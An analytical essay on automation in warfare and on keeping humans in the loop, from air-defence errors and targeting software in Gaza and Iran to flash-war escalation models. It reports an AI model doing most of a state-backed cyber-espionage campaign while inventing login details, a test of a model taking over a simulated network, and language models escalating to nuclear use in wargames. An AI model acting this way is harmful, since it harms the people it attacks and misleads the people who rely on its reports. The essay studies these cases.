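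The air force has kept people in the later trials too. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, combined tools from the earlier ones. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told reporters that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes an event in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew and researchers measured the operators' workload. The researchers hoped that good software would free people's attention for other things, an aim that makes sense only if people are meant to stay involved.

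### Do rivals leave any choice?

Even officials who would like to keep people in the loop may think they can't. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall allowed for people to watch what the AI does, but warned that a side whose people tried to intervene would also lose. People who supervise an AI on those terms have no real control over it, even if they are described as being on the loop.

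In *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras argue that the United States should lead in developing "empowered" military AI, which makes lethal decisions independently. They find this frightening, but they distinguish "we should not do it" from "we cannot do it" and think moral objections have rarely stopped new weapons. They also believe that Russia and China have special reasons to develop such AI. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations and will find soldiers scarce. Their authoritarian rulers fear coups, and machines would be less of a threat to them than soldiers. Both countries also fear that the United States will develop the technology first. Hill and Gerras conclude that the United States should build such systems and use its strength to negotiate limits on the most dangerous ones, because "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms".

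Hill and Gerras appeal to "simple game theory" without writing the game down. It presumably looks something like this, where the first number in each cell is what Blue gets, the second is what Red gets, and higher is better:

| | Red keeps people in | Red takes people out |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue keeps people in** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Blue takes people out** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Blue does better by taking people out of the loop whether Red keeps them in (4 against 3) or takes them out (2 against 0). The same is true for Red, so both take people out and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both kept people in. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how states could end up with automated war without wanting it.

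The result depends on assuming that taking people out carries no penalty in itself. If any side that does it loses 1.5, Blue gets 2.5 when it alone takes people out, which is worse than the 3 it gets when both sides keep them in. Blue will then keep people in as long as it expects Red to. If it expects Red to take them out, it will do the same, because it still prefers 0.5 to 0. With a penalty of 2.5, Blue does better by keeping people in whatever Red does. These numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement, which is about the size of the penalty. Hill and Gerras's argument requires it to be small, and there are at least three reasons to think it might not be.

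One reason to keep people in the loop is that autonomous weapons may fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, bases its case on military effectiveness. It accepts that autonomy helps with processing data, speeding up command and fighting where communications are down. But an AI system can fail unpredictably in situations its training did not cover, and an enemy can create such situations on purpose. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND Corporation researcher quoted in Undark, calls these systems "brittle and unreliable". Even a commander with no moral objections would hesitate to field a swarm that might attack his own forces. The reply is that engineers fix faults, so the risk should fall over time, though more slowly if an enemy keeps looking for new ones.

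Governments may also fear losing command. Hill and Gerras think autonomous forces appeal to dictators because they put control in fewer hands. But a dictator who relies on them instead of on officers he distrusts has to trust the programmers who maintain the software and hope that nobody hacks it. He can question or transfer an officer he suspects, but he may not know how to check a program for code that would work against him. Democratic leaders have a milder version of this worry, since they have to answer for attacks they did not foresee. The last reason is fear of escalation, in which automated forces start or widen a war that neither government chose.

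How much these drawbacks matter can change. A state facing defeat may accept a swarm that sometimes hits the wrong trucks, so we can't safely predict from peacetime practice that states will always keep people in the loop. They will more likely build weapons able to work without people, hold that ability in reserve, and argue about when to use it. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, already proposes principles for employing lethal autonomous weapons.

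The evidence about what rivals intend is also weaker than talk of a race implies. China's National Defence University has a "Virtual AI Commander", but MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* describes it as a tool that plays the commander in simulated exercises. American forces also experiment with AI planners, and a Chinese analyst could cite DASH as proof that the United States means to automate command. Each side could easily mistake the other's research for a decision to remove people from the loop.

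Such a mistake would matter most in the middle version of the game, where each side keeps people in the loop only if it expects the other to. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that AI would shrink the time for decisions "from minutes to seconds", and it assumed that a race with China was unavoidable. Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, objects that this assumption leaves no room to ask whether to develop some of the technology at all. In the middle version, officials who accept the assumption will take people out of the loop because they expect their rivals to, and their rivals will see this and have good reason to do the same.

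## How much of the loop current forces have automated

Officials who assume that rivals are taking people out of the loop rarely specify which steps they mean. Weapons and software already used in war show how much has been automated better than research programmes do, and they vary widely in what they automate. Some ship defences automated nearly all of one small loop decades before Allen and Husain wrote about hyperwar, while the software used in the 2026 bombing of Iran automates part of the loop for thousands of targets.

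### Guns and missiles with an automatic mode

In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun carries out the whole loop by itself. It finds and judges a target, fires, tracks its own shells by radar to correct its aim, and stops when the target breaks up. It is effective over roughly the last one and a half kilometres of a missile's approach. A missile flying at 850 metres per second crosses that distance in under two seconds, so nobody could approve each burst. The crew decides only when to switch the automatic mode on and off.

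The Phalanx gun has fired at the wrong target. By the usual account, the Phalanx on the American frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode on 25 February 1991 when the nearby battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, the combat system on many American and allied warships, works over much longer distances and gives the crew more choices. Officers can approve each missile launch, or they can make one decision for a whole class of targets by writing rules in advance under which the system engages any track with a certain speed, height and heading. But the worst Aegis error happened with people in the loop. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for a fighter descending towards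 them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.

Patriot, a land-based missile system, has the best documented errors. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how. The Patriot computer compared the aircraft's flight path with its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery then sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed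 a missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew launched, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction. So a person was in the loop and had more time than a Phalanx operator would, but almost everything that person knew came from the software.

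The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as one of the causes, using the word to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to rely on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

Two more incidents during that war followed the same pattern. A Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). The AI Incident Database, which reprints that article, lists his death as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. In the other, a Patriot battery prepared to fire on an American F-16 near Najaf, but the pilot fired first and disabled the battery. Nobody on the ground was hurt. An expert quoted in the Los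 Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* expected investigators to examine the automated mode, in which the radar can lock on to a target without an operator.

A Pentagon task force later concluded that the batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to MIT Technology Review. The task force thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack, but it is much less suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. In an invented example, 10,000 friendly flights pass a group of batteries and the enemy fires ten anti-radiation missiles. If the software catches every missile and wrongly flags one flight in 2,000, it raises 15 alarms, five of them for friendly aircraft. If the enemy fires no such missiles, every alarm is false. The example shows why the British inquiry wanted criteria based on the missiles Iraq actually had.

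The 40 American batteries also had little or no contact with other systems, including the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and whose crews could in theory have told them to hold fire. The Patriots of 2003 did not meet the third condition, concurrency, because many weapons were active at once without common coordination. In this case, more coordination between machines might have saved lives.

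Forces still rely on these defences. At a briefing on 2 March 2026, General Dan Caine said that Patriots, other missile defences and navy destroyers had intercepted hundreds of Iranian ballistic missiles in just over two days, according to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). He praised the calm voices he heard from the operations centres, so people were following the battle, but he did not say how many launches anyone approved individually. He also reported the loss of three American F-15Es, which he said hostile fire did not cause. Misidentification remains a problem at sea too. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down, though both aviators survived, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril*.

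### Maven and the making of target lists

Project Maven has grown well beyond searching drone video. Its Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir, now combines intelligence, planning and orders on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition software marks a possible target, such as a truck, with a yellow box, and analysts review the label. A user selects the truck, and the system ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

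Maven automates much of the work of finding targets and matching them with weapons, while a person validates the target and gives the order. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. However, the exercises involved no real enemy, and those 20 or so people still made the decisions.

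Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, this means that automating all the collection could make the work up to 33 times as fast without reducing the time spent on analysis. An unnamed official credits image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and large language models with a further fivefold increase. If these gains multiply, the work is 50 times as fast, which would be possible only if people also spent less time on analysis. The figures are too imprecise to show that this has happened, but they do show how soon further gains in speed could require people to spend less time on analysis.

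Language models let officers question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used for this. Anthropic then refused to drop contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was about to move its classified AI work to other suppliers.

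Maven's known error rates are high. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. The software may have improved since, but figures like these are a strong reason to have someone check the yellow boxes.

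Advocates of such systems often say that better information will spare civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, but this does not prove that Maven was the cause, since the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

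### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel used two main programs to generate targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to an analyst, who decided whether to pass them on. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One of the officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

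At that speed, one officer could get through the entire list in about 206 hours. The officers also said they knew Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten, which would mean 3,700 people if that rate held for everyone it marked. According to the same report, strikes that relied on Lavender were routinely allowed to kill 5 to 20 civilians for each suspected junior militant.

The Israeli military denies this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that officers assess each strike to limit civilian harm. Both sides agree that people authorised the attacks, but they disagree about how much thought went into authorising them, and so about whether "in the loop" is an honest description.

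Gaza also shows that decisions about targets can be hurried even in a slow war. The programs produced names and buildings quickly, but aircraft often struck men hours or days later, at home with their families. Houses are fixed targets, so the attacks did not need to be near-instant, and the military could have taken longer than the 20 seconds it spent on each decision.

### A thousand targets in a day

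The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Many accounts of the war say AI helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The number comes from Caine's briefing on 2 March, and the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* repeats it. Caine did not mention AI in his prepared remarks. He called the attack the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" and referred to hundreds of preplanned targets.

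Over the following days, officials began to describe how the military was using AI. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said that it screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, according to Jewish World Review. On 11 March the commander of the war effort, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds, but that people would always decide what to shoot and when. He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. The next day the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained at a Palantir conference how Maven picks the best-placed unit for a strike and drafts a plan for it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can review damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within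 minutes.

The larger claims have weaker support. The Washington Post's unnamed sources said that Maven, with Claude, suggested "hundreds" of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes this and concludes that 1,000 targets were "selected and sorted", which is more than the sources said. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) openly assumes that Maven was central to the pace of the strikes, since the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its performance. Another report said the military relied on a "Claude-based system" for many core decisions, but Defense One (2026) points out that Claude was one component of Maven.

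CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's description of the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. CSIS and Cooper may have counted different things.

The slower pace after the first day also suggests that software did not set the limit. The total passed 13,000 by 6 April, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), an average of roughly 325 targets a day from the second day on. If quick target-finding had been the main reason for the first day's total, the pace should have dropped less. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that the original list was running out and that new targets take time to identify, validate and turn into an attack plan. Crews also needed rest and aircraft needed maintenance.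 AI may still have helped to compile the original list before the war, but in that case its speed mattered more during the preparations than in the fighting.

The number of strikes also doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. One team approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have an average of 86 seconds for each. Ten teams sharing the work would have over 14 minutes, and officers who had started weeks earlier could have spent days.

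It is even harder to assess how much Israel relied on software to find targets. The two countries struck more than 15,000 targets in the first two weeks, and Israel appears to have struck more than half of them, but these totals do not show which targets software helped to find.

### The school at Minab

One target on the first day was a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a military compound, but walls, separate entrances and a playground had since been added. Satellite images showed changes going back almost a decade. An analyst noticed some of them as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

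Early accounts mostly did not blame the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. But in September, Bloomberg reported, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

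Both accounts could be right. The database would have listed the school as a military site even without Maven, so AI probably did not create the error. But Maven seems to have made staff believe that a person or a system had checked the listing. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has reportedly found some anomalies. Software could therefore have helped catch the error if anyone had asked for this check before the war.

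This version still relies on unnamed officials. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Nothing published so far shows that an AI system chose on its own to attack the school.

People caught another error in time. CNN reported in September that an American special operations intelligence report, written partly with AI, contained a false claim that a Chinese ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air for an operation to intercept the ship when further checks showed that the report was wrong, but the slower process around the software gave people the chance to stop.

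### Drones that finish the flight alone

In Ukraine, autonomy is mainly a response to jamming. A pilot steers a small attack drone by video, and the enemy tries to break the radio link as the drone gets close. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. At about 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The software steers for those seconds, but a person has already observed, oriented and decided what to hit. Under the Pentagon's directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, like a homing missile.

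By 2025, both Russia and Ukraine had fielded drones that guide themselves to the target at the end of the flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that year that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. The higher hit rate is a strong reason to automate the end of the flight, but no reason to automate the choice of target.

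Choosing targets is much harder for the software. For *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed Ukrainian drone makers after the Minab strike. One developer, Matviyuk, said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. Every company Livingstone spoke to said it left the final strike decision to people. Manufacturers have an interest in sounding responsible, and a soldier at the front may use their products differently. But the makers are also admitting a technical weakness in their own products, which makes their claim more believable.

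Armies also counter jamming by improving the connection between drone and pilot. Many drones in Ukraine now trail a thin optical fibre that carries video and commands without radio. The fibre shortens the drone's range and can snag, but it lets the pilot stay in control until impact. This relieves a pressure that is often expected to force people out of the loop.

Drone swarms exist on a small scale. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People set the target and authorised the attack, and the drones then coordinated when each would strike. Swarmer had tested groups of around 25, while the drone unit in the German army's scenario had 20,000. Larger swarms have appeared in trials and advertising, but three drones attacking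 one position hardly amount to concurrency in Allen and Husain's sense.

### Cyber operations

The loop can be much shorter when software attacks software, because no missile has to reach a target. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking in. At the busiest times the model made thousands of requests, often several per second.

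If one campaign took 3,000 requests and people made six decisions, the human share was 0.2 per cent. As with the imaginary drone battle of 2027, the percentage doesn't measure how much those decisions mattered. The model also made mistakes, sometimes inventing login details or presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic's account is the main source for all this, and outside researchers complained that it contained too little technical evidence to verify.

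Later tests suggest that models can now do more. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published results from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The network had no defenders to notice the intrusion and respond, so the result measures ability under easy conditions. No armed force has shown that it runs operations this way in wartime.

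### How close each case comes

| Case | Steps automated | Who authorises | Time for a decision | Human decisions absent? | Near-instant? | Many coordinated actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | All | Crew, when they switch it on | Under 2 seconds | Yes, for each burst | Yes | No |
| Aegis, automatic rules | All, for targets that fit the rules | Officers who set the rules | Seconds | Yes, for each launch | Yes | Only if ships are linked |
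| Patriot, Tornado case | Detecting and classifying | Battery crew | About 1 minute | No | Nearly | No |
| Lavender in Gaza | Rating people as targets | Intelligence officers | Reportedly 20 seconds | No, but checks were reportedly thin | No | Many, loosely coordinated |
| Maven in Iran | Much of finding, ranking and planning | Officers | Not published | No | No | Yes |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Last part of the flight | Pilot | As long as the pilot takes | No | Only the steering | No |
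| 2025 espionage campaign | 80 to 90 per cent of the work | Operators, at 4 to 6 points | Often under a second | Mostly | Yes | Partly |

No case clearly meets all three conditions. The espionage campaign comes closest, but it involved no use of force. Among weapons, automatic ship defences come closest, but only at the tactical level. Navies already have the equipment to go further. If several Aegis ships shared their radar tracks and ran automatic rules against a large salvo, the fleet would be fighting a hyperwar in the 2017 sense for a few minutes, within limits its officers had set.

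The Iran campaign is the nearest case to hyperwar at the operational level, because software helped to organise thousands of strikes across a whole country. Many actions ran at the same time, as they would in hyperwar, but people were still involved and made all the strategic decisions. President Trump gave the final order, which included the words "No aborts", at 3.38 p.m. Washington time on 27 February, more than nine hours before the attack.

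Fast targeting did not settle the war either. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months later, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven could help officers hit 13,000 targets, but it was not designed to predict whether hitting them would make Iran give in.

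## Escalation that no one decides on

The American attack on Iran began with an order from the president, but many writers on military automation worry about what they call a flash war, in which automated forces react to each other and the fighting spreads before any leader has chosen it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes it as a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks that moves too fast for people to step in.

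### From a false contact to a war

Suppose two rivals, Blue and Red, patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats and have both set their defences to respond automatically. One night, software on a Blue boat mistakes a fishing vessel's radar for the targeting radar of a missile battery, and the boat starts jamming. The jamming stops Red's real battery on the coast from monitoring the strait. Jamming often comes just before an attack, so Red's programmers have set the battery to switch on its targeting radars when it is jammed. Blue's drones classify these radars as a threat and fire at them. Red's software detects the launch, fires at the boats, and sends Red's mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons so that Blue cannot destroy them there. Blue's satellites detect the launchers leaving, which looks like preparation for a larger attack.

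The two leaders learn of the fighting four minutes after the first mistake. Red has lost twelve soldiers at the radar site, and Blue has lost three boats. Each leader hears, accurately, that the other side has fired. The fishing vessel is recorded in a log file that nobody will read for days. Each rule was reasonable by itself, and nothing malfunctioned after the first mistake. The leaders can still stop, but they now have to explain the losses at home and trust an enemy who may be about to launch.

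The last steps towards a flash war may therefore be human decisions. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined such a case in PRISM, in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. Historians later agree that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, but nobody, including the people who ordered the strikes, is sure what caused the war. A rule that leaders must approve nuclear strikes would not have prevented the exchange, because they did approve it.

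Leaders could also set up automatic escalation themselves. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes governments that program their red lines into drone fleets and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. One violation sets off an automated reply, the reply crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and so on until almost everyone is dead. This requires no malfunction, since the drones do exactly what their governments told them to. Killing almost everyone would take tens of millions of drones, but the same mechanism would work with a few dozen boats.

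### The stock market crash of 2010

Scharre compares flash war to the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Falling prices led trading programs to sell, which pushed prices down further. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes a trillion-dollar crash over about 36 minutes, though prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre pointed out that people cannot intervene in milliseconds and asked whether wars could escalate in the same way.

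The comparison fits the start of a spiral well. Each trading firm knew its own program but not the others', and two enemies would know even less about each other's software because they keep it secret.

The 2010 flash crash is a poor guide to how a military spiral would end. During the crash, a futures exchange in Chicago stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Regulators also updated the "circuit breakers" that halt trading across the whole market after a steep fall, according to Defense One (2015). An exchange can halt trading because it runs the system everyone uses, and traders accept its rules. Enemies share no such authority, and as Scharre noted in Foreign Policy (2018), battlefields have no circuit breakers. Nor can anyone cancel a missile strike afterwards, as the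 exchanges cancelled trades. Markets also contain people who profit by buying when prices have fallen too far, whereas a government that responds weakly to an attack often expects to end up worse off.

A country can still put circuit breakers on its own forces. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania takes this idea from the trading halts for single stocks that were introduced after the crash. Blue might program its drones to fire no more than two missiles in ten minutes unless an officer approves more. This might have limited Blue's part in the battle in the strait. But if Red discovered the limit, it could attack with more boats than two missiles can stop. Blue could exempt shots at incoming missiles. Its forces could then always defend themselves but would need a person's approval to attack the shore.

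### When replies grow and when they fade

A toy model helps to separate speed from escalation, though it is far too simple to predict a real crisis. In the model, the first hostile act has size 1 and every reply is *k* times as large as the action it answers, so the *n*th reply has size *k*ⁿ. If machines reply every second and *k* is 1.2, the action after 60 seconds is 1.2⁶⁰, or about 56,000, times as large as the first. If *k* is 0.9, it is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002, times as large, and the exchange has died out. Even if the replies continued forever, all the actions together would total only 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, times the first act.

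If officers reply every ten minutes instead, the exchange with *k* = 1.2 takes ten hours to grow as much, which gives leaders time to notice and call each other. With *k* = 0.9, faster replies only make the exchange die out sooner. Speed is dangerous only if each reply is larger than the action that provoked it. Slow escalation can also end in war, as it did in 1914, when more than five weeks passed between the assassination in Sarajevo and a general European war.

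The model leaves out some limits on growth. Both sides would run out of weapons long before the 60th reply. Missiles also take time to arrive, so if each flight lasts 44 seconds, 60 missile attacks, each answering the last, would take 44 minutes. Replies every second are realistic mainly for jamming and cyber attacks.

The dispute about flash war is about what sets *k*. The rules people write partly determine it. An order to hit back 20 per cent harder, in the hope of deterring the enemy, sets *k* at 1.2. But *k* can exceed 1 even if both governments order strictly equal replies. If each side's software overestimates every attack by 20 per cent and answers the attack it thinks it detected, *k* is again 1.2, although nobody wanted to escalate. The exchange can also grow when only one side replies with more force than it received. If Red replies with 1.5 times the force it received and Blue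 with 0.7 times, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05. To end the exchange alone, Blue would have to reply with less than 0.67 times the force, which a government under attack may not dare to do.

### The pressure to strike first

Fear of being attacked can lead a state to strike first. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warns of "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure around military AI systems that are powerful but vulnerable. A drone fleet that depends on one data centre would be an example.

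Suppose, using invented numbers, that Blue expects to lose 100 if Red strikes first, 60 if Blue strikes first, and nothing if neither does. If *p* is the probability that Red is about to strike, Blue loses 100*p* on average by waiting, so it does better to strike only if *p* is above 60 per cent. Now suppose faster weapons make a first blow so effective that Blue would lose only 20 by striking first. The threshold falls to 20 per cent, and Blue may now start a war over an alarm it would once have waited out. Red can make the same calculation and see that Blue has become quicker to strike, which gives Red more reason to expect an attack and to strike first itself.

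Automation can also raise the threshold. If Red scatters thousands of cheap drones that Blue cannot find, Blue might lose 90 even by striking first, which would put the threshold at 90 per cent. The effect therefore depends largely on whether automated forces are easier to hide or easier to destroy than the forces they replace.

### People with autonomous forces

How people use automation also affects *k*. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a war game in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, much as a government might by sending an aircraft carrier. Signalling this way with automation is worrying because it means giving up some of the ability to stop.

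RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that an enemy wants to de-escalate. If Red's boats withdraw two kilometres as a gesture, an officer might recognise it, but software that only tracks threats might record a move to a better firing position.

These findings come from a single game in a study that RAND calls exploratory. They show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how often speed would cause it or whether the same players would have escalated with slower weapons.

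### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate many more crises if language models play the leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let copies of one model govern eight imaginary nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

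No model de-escalated by a statistically significant amount in any scenario, and escalation scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn. In the scenario with no initial conflict, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 per cent, not the 256 per cent that Rivera and colleagues report. Nuclear strikes were about 0.2 per cent of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose in that scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 chose none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes 7 per cent of the time. All these models are now long out of date, and even in 2024 the researchers presented the work as a proof of concept.

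*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' choices.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a nuclear crisis to manage. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides declared an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per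 cent of the time.

Payne also built accidents into the games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. If the chance is 10 per cent and each side takes ten such actions, the chance of at least one accident is 88 per cent. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen nearly all of the escalation itself, up to a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, before the accident rule turned those actions into all-out war.

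But the rules of the game rewarded escalation. Whoever chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a big enough lead won the game. Deadlines also made a large difference. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, GPT-5.2's most severe action in a typical game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that game design explains much of the escalation by AI models in wargames. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed neighbours with a border dispute. The models found ways to defuse the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the game gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

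Other analysts blame the models' training text, which they think contains plenty of deterrence theory and little about de-escalation. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version cannot settle this. Their models wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's picked from a list, and that may also have mattered. League and Dawson propose several hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

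*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the game with single multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The models chose either nuclear use or nuclear threats 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference is not necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. The researchers asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

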